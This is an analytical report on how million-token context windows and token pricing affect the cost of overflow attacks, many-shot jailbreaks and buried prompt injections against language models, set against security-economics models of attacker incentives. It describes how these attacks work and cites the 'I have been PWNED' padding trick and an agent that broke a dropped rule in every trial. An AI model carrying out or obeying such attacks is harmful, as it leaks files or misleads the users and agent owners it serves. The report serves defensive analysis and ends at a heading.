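# Longer Context Windows and the Cost of Attacking Language Models

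## Context windows, the attacks that use them, and who pays for the tokens

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting what should follow the text so far. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons. Businesses also connect them to email, files and the web so that they can work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps. A user may attack a model to get an answer it would normally refuse, and an outsider may attack someone else's agent to make it leak a file or recommend the wrong product. The cost of such attacks depends partly on how much text a model can take in at once, which has grown roughly 250-fold since early 2023.

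### Tokens and the window they share

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, estimates in its price list, *Pricing*, that a token in English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. It also estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens, a large page of software documentation about 25,000, and a research paper PDF about 125,000.

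The context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, including its own output. It holds text from several parties. An application's developer usually starts it with system instructions, which are standing rules such as "answer only questions about our airline". The user's messages and attached documents follow, along with the model's earlier replies. If the model can use tools, the window also holds descriptions of the tools and everything the tools return, such as search results and program output. The descriptions of Anthropic's tools for operating a web browser alone add about 6,600 tokens to a request.

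All of this reaches the model as a single sequence. Markers indicate which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, but no hard barrier separates them. The model gives a developer's rule more weight than a sentence on a web page only because it was trained to, and it does so imperfectly.

Input and output share the context window. The models in Google's Gemini 4 family have a single limit of 1,048,576 tokens for both, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), and the output includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which input can fill at most 922,000, so 128,000 are always reserved for output.

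### From 4,000 tokens to a million

In early 2023, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT had a context window of about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 words. Google previewed a million-token window a year later with Gemini 1.5 Pro, but windows of that size were slow to become common. In September 2025, Anthropic still offered one only for Claude Sonnet 4, in beta, and only to customers in its higher usage tiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released at the end of that year, had a 400,000-token window, as the technology news site eWeek reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

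By late 2026, a context window of about a million tokens is the norm. Anthropic includes one with every Claude model from version 4.6 onward, and Google Cloud hosts million-token models from Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as well as the Gemini 4 models. The maximum has changed little since 2024, but more models now reach it, and the cost of filling it has changed.

### What the tokens cost

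Providers charge software developers by the token, with separate rates for input and output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model for technical work at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Gemini 4 Carbon has cost $4 and $20 since a promotional price ended on December 1, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

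Long inputs used to carry a surcharge almost everywhere, and with some models they still do. In 2025 Anthropic doubled the input price of Claude Sonnet 4, from $3 to $6 per million tokens, for requests above 200,000 tokens, and applied the higher rate to the whole request. According to Skila AI's *Anthropic Cut Long-Context Pricing in Half* (2026), Anthropic dropped the surcharge on March 13, 2026, and now charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one. Google still doubles the input price of the older Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens. Its table for Gemini 4 lists only one rate, although a general footnote on the same price list still refers to a second. Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), a guide for developers, follows the table and lists the price of Gemini 4 Argon as the same at any length.

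OpenAI's pricing is less clear. In September 2026, it listed separate long-context prices for its GPT-6 models, with input at twice the normal rate. Its November list has one rate per model, but TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry, reports that requests with more than 272,000 input tokens still cost twice the normal rate for all input and 1.5 times the normal rate for output. A 500,000-token prompt to that model therefore costs either $4 or $8, depending on which source is right.

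Providers can store the processed form of the start of a prompt, a practice called caching, and charge much less when a later request begins with the same text. On Claude Fable 5.2, cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, one fortieth of the normal price. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour.

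| Model | Window (tokens) | Input, per million | Cached input, per million | Surcharge for long input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | $8.00 | $0.20 | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | $8.00 | $0.40 | Sources conflict |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | $4.00 | $0.20 | None in the model's price table |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,048,576 | $1.50 | $0.075 | None in the model's price table |

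On Claude Fable 5.2, a prompt of 1,000 tokens costs $0.008 and a prompt of 500,000 tokens costs $4. An answer of 1,000 tokens adds $0.04 to either. That is five times the price of the short prompt but a hundredth of the price of the long one, so anyone who sends very long prompts pays almost entirely for input.

Caching makes it much cheaper to send the same long text repeatedly with different endings. A hundred prompts of 500,000 tokens each would cost $400 at the full rate. If the sender stores the text for an hour and sends all the requests within that hour, the first costs $8 and the other 99 cost 10 cents each. The total is $17.90, or about 18 cents a prompt, excluding the endings and the answers.

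Long prompts have also become cheaper. Half a million tokens of input to Claude Sonnet 4 cost $3 in September 2025, including the surcharge. The same amount costs $1 on its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In early 2023, a user of a model with a 4,000-token context window could not have sent a prompt that long at any price, and this limited attacks that depend on length more than price did.

### Three attacks that depend on length

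An overflow attack supplies so much text that earlier instructions drop out of the context window or too little room remains for the output. According to the usual description, repeated in AI Toolbox's guide to Gemini, the oldest tokens drop out first when a conversation outgrows the window. These are often the developer's rules. Pushing them out of a 4,000-token window takes a few pages of text, but a million-token window takes about 750,000 words, and that much input costs about $8 on Claude Fable 5.2. The attack also depends on the application letting its rules drop out. Some applications reject requests that are too long, and many agents use compaction, replacing older history with a summary when the window fills.

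Many-shot prompting is a kind of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The user fills the prompt with many examples of a model complying with harmful requests, so that the real model continues the pattern. This misuses a legitimate technique. Google Cloud's *Long context* recommends that developers put hundreds or thousands of worked examples of a task in one prompt, since a model can learn from them about as well as from additional training, and points out that caching makes this much more economical. The window limits how many examples fit. If each takes 200 tokens, a 4,000-token window holds at most 20 and a million-token window holds 5,000. A user can also use length more simply in a jailbreak, by padding the prompt with harmless text only to make it longer.

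In a buried injection, a third party hides an instruction in a long document, web page or message that a model will read on someone else's behalf. The instruction might tell an assistant to forward a file, or to rank one job applicant above the rest. It can be a single sentence, and the attacker never needs to address the model directly. A longer window increases exposure because the model can take in more text that strangers may have written. A 4,000-token model could hold one average web page at a time and had no room for a research paper, while a million-token model can hold about 400 such pages or eight such papers.

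### What an attack costs the attacker

The attacker's costs fall under three heads: finding an attack that works, making each attempt, and being caught.

Finding an attack takes skilled work and many trial prompts, but the attacker pays for this only once, so the development cost per success falls as the attack is reused. A method that costs $1,000 to develop adds $100 to the cost of each success if it succeeds ten times, and 10 cents if it succeeds ten thousand times. This is why a universal jailbreak, which works on most harmful requests in a domain, is worth much more than a trick that works on a single question.

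Each attempt uses tokens and takes some time. Some attackers pay less for the tokens than the price lists suggest. Anthropic charges half the normal price for batches of requests that can wait. Criminals using stolen accounts pay nothing, and chatbot subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so a very long prompt uses up their allowance without adding to their bill.

An attacker who is caught may lose their account, face a criminal investigation, or lose the method once the provider learns of it and trains against it. Providers have been investing in measures that increase these risks. Anthropic by default keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and automatically sends many queries that its biology and cybersecurity safeguards flag to less capable models. Since November 2026, Google Cloud has let companies that resell its models attach an anonymous label to each end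 user, so that it can trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the reseller's whole project.

The middle item, the attempts themselves, can be measured by cost per success, which is the average amount spent on an attempt divided by the share of attempts that work. An attack that costs 2 cents an attempt and works 5% of the time takes 20 attempts on average to succeed once, so its cost per success is $0.02 / 0.05 = $0.40. Researchers often publish a different success rate, the share of tested goals they reached after some number of tries, and dividing by that would make an attack look cheaper than it is.

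Cost per success is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a 500,000-token prompt at $4 an attempt costs $4 per success even if it always works. A 2-cent prompt costs the same per success if it works 0.5% of the time. A jailbreaker who pays full price therefore has reason to choose the long prompt only where short ones almost always fail, or where each failure carries a serious risk. Caching makes the long prompt worthwhile in many more cases. At 18 cents an attempt, a long prompt that always works costs as much per success as a 2-cent prompt that works about 11% of the time.

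A low success rate also increases the risk of detection, which the formula leaves out, because each failed attempt gives the provider another chance to notice. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of detection, 20 attempts carry a risk of about 18%. For an attacker with much to lose, this may matter far more than the 40 cents. To decide whether the attack is worth making, the attacker has to weigh all three costs against the expected gain.

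### Who pays

A jailbreaker is normally the model's user and so pays for every token of every attempt. Someone who plants an injection in a document is not the user, so whoever runs the model that reads the document pays for those tokens. That is usually the victim or a company that serves the victim.

According to their price lists, Anthropic bills customers for the content of any web page a model fetches and counts search results as input both when they arrive and in later turns of the conversation, while OpenAI bills search content at the model's normal rates. Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5.2 opens a 25,000-token documentation page with an injection in the middle. The first reading costs the agent's owner about 20 cents. If the page stays in the window for another 50 steps, the owner pays for it 50 more times, which comes to about 25 cents with caching and $10 without. The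 attacker pays for a web page or an email, and that cost doesn't rise with the number of agents that read it.

Google is a partial exception. Google Cloud charges for each search a Gemini model makes but not for the input tokens the search returns, so the provider covers the cost of processing those tokens and the attacker still does not pay.

The victim is also unlikely to notice the attack from the bill, because the agent would have read the document anyway and a one-sentence injection adds perhaps 30 tokens. Anthropic lets customers limit how much of a fetched page enters the context window, as protection against unexpectedly large pages. A low limit may cut off an injection near the end of a page, along with the legitimate text there.

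An attacker who plants an injection has to find a wording that works, probably by testing it on a model at his own expense, and get the text in front of the right agent. He may never learn whether it succeeded, which makes the wording harder to improve, and he bears the consequences if the text is traced back to him. These difficulties hardly depend on the price of tokens or the length of the document. A surcharge on long inputs makes many-shot prompting more expensive for the attacker, but when the injection is in a long document, the person under attack pays the surcharge.

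Who pays for the tokens depends more on how the text reaches the model than on the type of attack. An attacker who types an overflow attack into a chat window pays for up to a million tokens. If the same text is in a file that an agent opens for someone else, the agent's owner pays for them.

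## Economic models of when an attack is worth making

Since the early 2000s, economists and computer scientists have modelled how attackers weigh the costs of an attack against the expected gain, mostly for bank fraud, viruses and data theft. Their formulas depend little on the kind of system under attack, so with some adjustments they also apply to language models.

### The break-even condition

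Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, G the attacker's gain from a success, and n the number of times the attacker uses the method. Let F be the fixed cost of finding a method that works, and c the cost of each attempt, including the expected cost of being caught. The attack pays if

n × p × G > F + n × c

Dividing both sides by n × p gives the condition for a single success:

G > c/p + F/(n × p)

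The first term on the right is the cost per success. The second is each success's share of the development cost.

Suppose a method costs $1,000 to develop and 2 cents per attempt, works 5% of the time, and earns $2 per success. The average attempt brings in 10 cents and costs 2 cents, so the attacker recovers the $1,000 after 12,500 attempts. If the defender cuts the success rate to 1%, the average attempt brings in 2 cents, which only covers its own cost, and the attacker never recovers the $1,000.

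The gain has to be an average over all attempts, including failures, as Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research stresses in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). The cost has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which is often the hard part. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the transfer and forwards the money in a form the bank can't recall. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley argues that the supply of mules limits this crime more than the supply of passwords does, which is why stolen credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. G can therefore be far smaller than the victim's possible loss.

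### How much a defender should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, took the defender's side. A firm in their model has some information to protect, such as a customer list. A breach would cost the firm λ. An attack occurs with probability t, and it succeeds with probability v if the firm adds no protection. Gordon and Loeb combine the first two numbers into L = t × λ, so a firm that does nothing expects to lose v × L. Spending z on security lowers the probability that an attack succeeds from v to S(z, v). The net benefit of spending is then

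[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

In these models, each extra dollar a firm spends reduces the risk by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly a dollar.

To get a numerical answer, they studied two classes of breach function, in which α and β measure how productive security spending is:

S(z, v) = v / (αz + 1)^β, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1

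S(z, v) = v^(αz + 1), with α > 0

For both classes, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss v × L, and often much less. In the first class with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the firm should spend $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss, if every attack would succeed (v = 1). If half would succeed, it should spend about $41,400, or 21% of an expected loss of $200,000. If a quarter or fewer would succeed, it should spend nothing.

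For the second class, with the same α and L, the firm should spend money on security only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, the information is so exposed that an affordable amount of security barely helps, which can make a severe vulnerability a poor place to spend a security budget.

The 37% limit holds only if the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes, and the possible loss is not catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb exclude the protection of national assets because those losses could be catastrophic. The limit also requires that new security spending involve no fixed cost, since any fixed cost comes on top of the 37%.

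Whether the limit holds also depends on the shape of the breach function. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, note that later proofs extended the limit to every breach function that is log-convex in z. Roughly, this means each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the last one did. The economist Kjell Hausken showed that the limit can fail when returns on spending rise at first, as they would for a defence that does little until it is nearly complete.

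The most important assumption for deterrence is that t, the probability of an attack, is fixed. The firm's spending affects whether an attack succeeds but not whether anyone attacks. Gordon and Loeb made this assumption for simplicity, and it means their model can't show when a defence makes attackers give up.

### An attacker who reacts

Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who also makes the best of the situation. The defender moves first and brings the success probability of a single attempt down from v to s. The attacker sees s and chooses a number of attempts, y, each of which costs c. One success is enough to win G, and further successes add nothing. The chance of at least one success in y independent attempts is

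T(s, y) = 1 − (1 − s)^y

and the attacker chooses y to maximise

G × T(s, y) − c × y

Solving this gives a threshold. The attacker makes no attempt at all if

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

When c is small compared with G, the right-hand side is close to c/G, so the attacker stops roughly where s × G = c, which is the break-even condition without the fixed cost.

In one of their examples, a success is worth 10 to the attacker and costs the defender 10, each attempt costs 1, and attempts initially succeed 75% of the time. The breach function belongs to Gordon and Loeb's first class, with α and β both equal to 1. Their formulas give these results:

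| Defender's spending | Success rate per attempt | Attacker's best number of attempts | Chance of a breach | Attacker's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.8 | 86% | 5.8 |
| 2.15 | 23.8% | 3.7 | 63% | 2.6 |
| 4.0 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | 0.9 |
| 6.9 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As the defender spends more, the attacker's effort nearly doubles before it falls. It rises at first because the prize is still worth having and a better defence means that winning it takes more attempts. A defender who counted attacks might conclude that the spending had failed, although breaches were becoming less likely and the attacker was earning less. Attacking stops being profitable once the defender has spent 6.9, an amount Ebel and Mitra call the Price of Deterrence.

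Paying this amount is the defender's best choice in this example, even though it is 69% of the possible loss. With the same numbers, Gordon and Loeb's formula recommends spending only 1.74, because it doesn't account for the attacker's ability to try again. With other values, the best choice may be to spend less than full deterrence requires, or nothing. Ebel and Mitra call these three policies "all in", "some" and "none", and find that a small change in the initial vulnerability can switch the best choice from "all in" to "none".

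These results depend heavily on the price of an attempt. If an attempt in the example cost 0.1 instead of 1, the defender would have to reduce the success rate to about 1% to stop the attacks. That would mean spending about 74, more than seven times the possible loss, which no rational defender would do. When attempts are cheap, full deterrence can therefore cost more than it is worth, even where a partial defence is still worth buying.

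The model covers one target and one prize. It fits an attacker who wants a particular secret from a particular company better than one who has a universal jailbreak and can profit from it repeatedly. It also assumes that the attacker knows s in advance, and it leaves out fixed costs, an omission that Ebel and Mitra acknowledge.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

Many people choose weak passwords, use them on several accounts and ignore warnings, yet estimates put the share of internet users who have an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), explain this by looking at an attacker who goes after a whole population at once. In simplified notation, the attacker's expected profit from trying one method on n users is

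U = (1 − q) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is the gain from that user, q is the probability that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud anyway, and C(n) is the cost of reaching all n users. The attacker can't tell in advance which users are easy to fool, so the gains from the few careless users have to cover the cost of the many failed attempts.

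Their example is a user who uses her dog's name as the password for a bank account holding $100. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that software can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. One user in a million meets all three conditions. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to split the money. Each attacker's expected gain per user attacked falls from $100 to a ten-thousandth of a cent. Careless users are safe here because there are too few of them to make the attack profitable.

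Florêncio and Herley give five reasons why an attack that is technically possible may never happen. The success rate may be too low, the average value of a victim may be too low, too many attackers may be after the same victims, the service provider may stop most of the fraud, or the attacker may have a cheaper method. They illustrate the last reason with a flaw that researchers found in Europe's chip-and-PIN payment cards. Criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which had no PIN to defeat.

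Competition between attackers protects a language model less than it protects a bank account. Florêncio and Herley assume that an attacker can't take what another has already taken. But a jailbreaker who gets forbidden instructions out of a model doesn't stop the next one from getting them too. The assumption does hold for an injection that makes an agent send money, since the account can be emptied only once.

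The cost term C(n) separates two kinds of attack. In a scalable attack, cost grows more slowly than the number of victims, as with spam. A targeted attack requires work on each victim, so its cost grows in proportion to their number. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, argued that a targeted attacker reaches so few people that each must be worth much more than average. The attacker therefore needs a population in which a few people hold most of the value and outsiders can see who they are. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes him as saying that in scalable attacks "you attack everyone as often as possible."

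Picking the right victims is difficult. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley considers an attacker who needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, in a population where one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. The attacker needs a visible feature that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. Few tests in any field are that good; by Herley's figures, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with cancer than among those without it.

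Attacks on language models can be scalable or targeted. A prompt injection on a public web page that thousands of agents read is scalable, while one written for a particular company's assistant is targeted. Jailbreaking has elements of both, because anyone can reuse a method at no further development cost, but each use still requires its own tokens.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that cheap language models let criminals reach many victims and still tailor the attack to each. They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit for it. Tailoring raises the profit per victim but used to require human labour, so criminals settled for generic methods such as encrypting everyone's files and demanding a ransom. A language model can read each victim's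 messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. As a test, they searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A conventional tool processed the emails for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, with a precision just below 70%. A language model found over 600 with a precision above 95%. The cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so the extra expense paid off only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make such attacks profitable eventually, even if they weren't yet.

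Evidence since then is mixed. According to Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), 54% of recipients click on the links in AI-automated phishing emails, against 12% for ordinary ones, but filters are equally likely to block both kinds. In Florêncio and Herley's formula, that would raise p about 4.5 times and leave q unchanged, a large gain for the attacker if clicks turn into money at the same rate. net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, a commentator's report from a workshop on security economics, mentions models for creating scams and deepfakes for as little as $30 a month, but also reports that Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found little early effect on cybercrime from "vibe coding", in which a language model writes software from plain-language instructions. The commentator adds that the lower levels of the business have long used a lot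 of automation. The vibe-coding study concerned writing software, though, while Carlini and colleagues were mainly interested in what a model could do with victims' data.

### Weakest links, layers and displacement

The models so far give the attacker one method and the defender one defence. Real systems have several of each, and how they combine affects the value of strengthening any one defence. Varian distinguishes three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the walls of a city as his example. In the total effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work on one wall. In the weakest link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point, because attackers will climb over there. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and safety depends only on the highest.

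When safety depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. When it depends on the weakest link, the person with the least to gain sets the level of safety, because nobody benefits from doing more than the person who does the least. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable.

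Varian also considers a single defender against a single attacker, where the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking.

Most systems built on language models have several layers of defense, but also several routes an attacker can take. If a harmful request has to get past both a filter and the model's own training, and each independently lets through 10%, only 1% succeed. Strengthening either layer lowers that rate. But if another route to the same goal works 5% of the time at the same cost, the attacker will take it, and will still succeed 5% of the time even if the first route's defenses become ten times stronger. The Cloud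 Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this structure an "OR-of-ANDs" and argues that AI increases the attacker's advantage by making it easier to find and exploit an open route.

A defender who knew all the routes could close them in order, starting with the cheapest for the attacker. Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* models a defender who faces n possible threats, can block each by paying for a matching defence, and is unsure which is the weakest point. The attacker finds that point and uses it, the defender blocks it, and the attacker moves to the next weakest. It can then be rational to let some attacks succeed, because each one shows the defender where to spend money, and the alternative is to pay for defences that no attacker would have tested. This works only if the defender can afford a single successful attack.

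The attacker's move to the next weakest point is an example of displacement, in which attackers switch to another method or target when one becomes more expensive. Displacement can cancel a defence's benefit to society while leaving the defender better off. Ransbotham and Mitra studied the immediate disclosure of software flaws by researchers, and thought it possible and perhaps likely that such disclosure protects security firms' customers partly by turning attackers towards everyone else. Displacement may still do some good if the second-best method succeeds less often, reaches fewer people or causes less harm.

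Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, also assume a large fixed cost for developing a new exploit. An attacker who already has one that works gains little from a second until defenders have blocked the first on many machines. Their model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per software version, prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. They found all three patterns in data on about two million attack signatures. Attackers may now be adopting new vulnerabilities faster. Virtualization Review reports that the window for installing patches, once measured in weeks, can now be days or hours because attackers turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits so fast. The model would predict this change if exploits had become cheaper to develop.

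### When a higher cost deters

These models can be combined by adding the attacker's alternatives to the break-even condition. Let A be the profit from the best other use of the attacker's time and money, or zero if there is none. The attacker will use a method only if

n × (p × G − c) − F > A

A defender can reduce the left-hand side by lowering p, raising c or raising F, but this deters the attacker only if the left-hand side falls below A. Four conditions make that likely.

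A small increase in cost deters an attacker only if the attacker is already near break-even. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example makes 100,000 attempts. The attempts bring in $10,000 and cost $2,000, and development costs $1,000, which leaves a profit of $7,000, or 7 cents an attempt. The attack would stop being profitable if the cost of an attempt rose from 2 cents to 9. If each success were worth $2,000 instead of $2, the cost could rise to almost $100 an attempt before that happened. Small increases in cost are therefore more likely to deter spammers than people after something valuable.

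The attacker must also pay for failed attempts. Halving the success rate doubles the cost per success, unless attempts are free, in which case the attacker can make twice as many. Failed attempts can be expensive even on stolen credentials, because the attacker risks being caught. Even when attempts are free, a lower success rate matters if the attacker can't retry at will. If only 1,000 agents will ever read a planted page, it means fewer successes, and the proceeds may no longer cover the fixed cost.

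The attacker must have no cheaper substitute, which means that A is low in the formula. If one method earns $7,000 and the next best earns $6,500, any measure that costs the attacker more than $500 will make him switch. Further spending on defending against the first method then has no effect on him. The substitute may be another way to attack the same model, a different model with weaker safeguards, or a source of the same information that involves no model.

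Finally, the attacker must be unable to spread the cost over many uses. If a more robust model raises the cost of finding a working method from $1,000 to $10,000, an attacker who needs one success pays $9,000 more for it, while one who succeeds 50,000 times pays only 18 cents more per success. Once someone publishes the method, everyone else can use it with almost no development cost. The defender can shorten the method's useful life by retraining the model or updating a filter as soon as the method becomes known. This reduces n, so the attacker spreads the cost of finding the method over fewer successes.

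The second condition applies to measures that lower p, the fourth to measures that raise F, and the other two to every measure. Training a model to resist attack usually lowers p and raises F, since attack methods become less reliable and harder to find. Even if a lower success rate deters nobody, it may still be worthwhile. In Ebel and Mitra's example, the chance of a breach falls from 93% to 63% even as the attacker increases his effort.

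### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these attackers want money. Florêncio and Herley exclude revenge, curiosity, fame, and attackers who know their victims. Carlini and colleagues also set aside ideology, spying and national security. One can assign a value of G to attackers with these other motives, but it may be very large and outsiders cannot estimate it. Someone who jailbreaks a model for fun may even count the attempts as a benefit, which makes c negative. A lower success rate will then not deter him as long as he still enjoys trying.

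The other quantities are also hard to know. Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for finding the probability of an attack or of its success, and that very large losses are especially hard to estimate. Attackers have the same problem, because they learn p only after some attempts. Ebel and Mitra suggest that either party could exploit this by spreading false estimates. Attackers would be deterred for a while if a defence looked stronger than it is, and would lose money on attempts if it looked weaker.

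The formulas also treat attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success, but attacks on language models can violate this assumption. A prompt that fails once may fail every time it is repeated. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the wording may become more likely to succeed with each attempt, in which case the average success rate understates the threat from a persistent attacker.

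Gordon and Loeb count only the losses of the firm that pays for the defence. With language models, one company often trains the model, another builds an agent on it and a third loses the file. The developer may spend too little on robustness even if it follows the formula exactly, because most of the loss falls on others. For total-effort systems, Varian proposes making the party that can prevent failure most cheaply pay for the losses it causes everyone else. He finds that this isn't enough in general for weakest-link systems, where a court has to set a standard of care for each party and hold liable whoever falls short of it.

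## Evidence from system design: overflow attacks

An overflow attack works by filling the context window, so its cost depends on the size of the window and what the application does when the window is full. Developers decide both, and they publish most of the details. These details can show that an attack is possible and what it would cost, but not how often anyone tries it. The best-known real case of an agent losing its instructions, in February 2026, was an accident.

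### Pushing the rules out of the window

*Context window overflow*, a post on the Amazon Web Services security blog, describes the window as a first-in, first-out buffer and illustrates this with a bot whose window holds 20 tokens. Half of those tokens hold the developer's instructions to be helpful and answer questions. A user then sends a long message telling the bot to be mischievous and call everyone a potato, followed by a question about the largest US state. The message pushes the developer's instructions out of the window, and the bot replies, "You are a potato. Alaska."

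This is only a diagram, and the post's examples with real output are hard to interpret. In one, a prompt repeats a short string 10,000 times and then asks for the names of other users. The model returns a table of names, which AWS treats as leaked training data. But the table begins with John Doe, the standard placeholder name, so the model may have made the names up. AWS doesn't name the model or show that its window overflowed.

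### Leaving no room for the answer

Another kind of overflow attack leaves the developer's instructions in place and uses up the space for the answer. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes how it arose in a competition in which more than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts. In most of the challenges, contestants had to make a model output only the phrase "I have been PWNED". One team's prompt made ChatGPT produce the phrase, but ChatGPT then kept writing, which didn't count. The team added thousands of tokens to the input, which left room for an answer of only five tokens.

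The organisers deducted a point for every token to discourage long prompts, but the penalty was too small to matter. They also doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT. Their formula starts from 100,000 points, although their worked example starts from 10,000. Even with the lower figure, a 4,000-token attack on ChatGPT earned 2 × (10,000 − 4,000) = 12,000 points before an adjustment for difficulty, while a 500-token attack on another model earned 9,500.

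The trick is of little use against current models. Anyone who calls a model directly can limit the length of the answer with a setting, so the trick helps only an attacker who controls the text but not the settings. OpenAI prevents it on GPT-6 Astra by reserving 128,000 tokens for output. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's developer interface accepts requests that leave too little room for the answer, at least for Claude 4.5 and later models. The model stops when the window is full, and the interface reports why, so the application can discard the incomplete answer. Any reasoning before the answer also counts towards the limit, so a model that reasons first would use up five spare tokens before it began to answer.

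### What it costs to fill a window

If input costs p dollars per token and the window holds W tokens, filling it once costs W × p dollars. The cost rises in proportion to window size unless the provider charges extra for long prompts. The table below compares Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model on OpenAI's September 2026 price list. Luna's input cost 10 cents per million tokens in short prompts and 20 cents in long ones.

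| Tokens of input | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2, cached | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.2 cents | 0.08 cents | 0.04 cents |
| 128,000 | $1.02 | 2.6 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 1,000,000 | $8.00 | 20 cents | 20 cents |

From the smallest window to the largest, the cost rises 250-fold on Claude, in proportion to window size, and 500-fold on Luna because of the surcharge. The choice of model matters as much as the window size. A million tokens on Luna cost a fifth as much as 128,000 on Claude Fable 5.2.

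Limiting the length of each message makes the attack more expensive, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If an attacker fills a million-token window with ten messages of 100,000 tokens each, the model reads 100,000 tokens for the first message, 200,000 for the second and so on, or 5.5 million in total. On Claude Fable 5.2, that costs $44 without caching and about $11 with it, excluding the model's answers.

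These prices deter only attackers who pay for their own tokens. When someone attacks an airline's free support chatbot, the airline pays for the tokens, so the attacker's only limits are the time the attack takes and how much text the chatbot will accept.

### What happens to text that doesn't fit

If the application rejects input that is too long, as several services do, the attacker can't push the rules out of the window no matter how much they spend. FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, may reject a request if the input and the requested output together exceed the window, according to *What is context length, and what limits apply to it?* Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, raises an error if the instructions, messages and tool descriptions are too long for the model. Anthropic's developer API keeps earlier turns in full.

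Chat applications often handle long conversations less strictly. According to Anthropic's help pages, the Claude app rejects a message that is too long for the chat, but for paying users who have turned on code execution, it summarises earlier messages as the conversation nears the limit. Anthropic's developer documentation adds that chat interfaces can also remove the oldest messages first. AWS's description is therefore right for some applications, but not for language models in general.

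The attack also remains possible where an application keeps less history than the model allows. AWS gives several reasons for this, including server settings, batch processing and limits set by developers. If a chatbot runs on a million-token model but keeps only the last 8,000 tokens, flooding it costs about 6 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's price, and a larger model window would not raise that cost.

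In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested a component of this kind from AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. The component keeps only the most recent messages, so it dropped a rule given early in the session every time. An agent running on the model DeepSeek-V4 then broke the rule in all 20 trials. Another Microsoft product, Agent Framework, protects system messages from removal.

AWS advises developers to enforce token limits with ordinary code instead of instructions to the model, and to count the system instructions and the expected answer toward the limit. It also recommends error messages that don't reveal the limit. Since model providers publish their context windows, such messages can hide only a lower limit that the developer has set.

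### Rules lost in compaction

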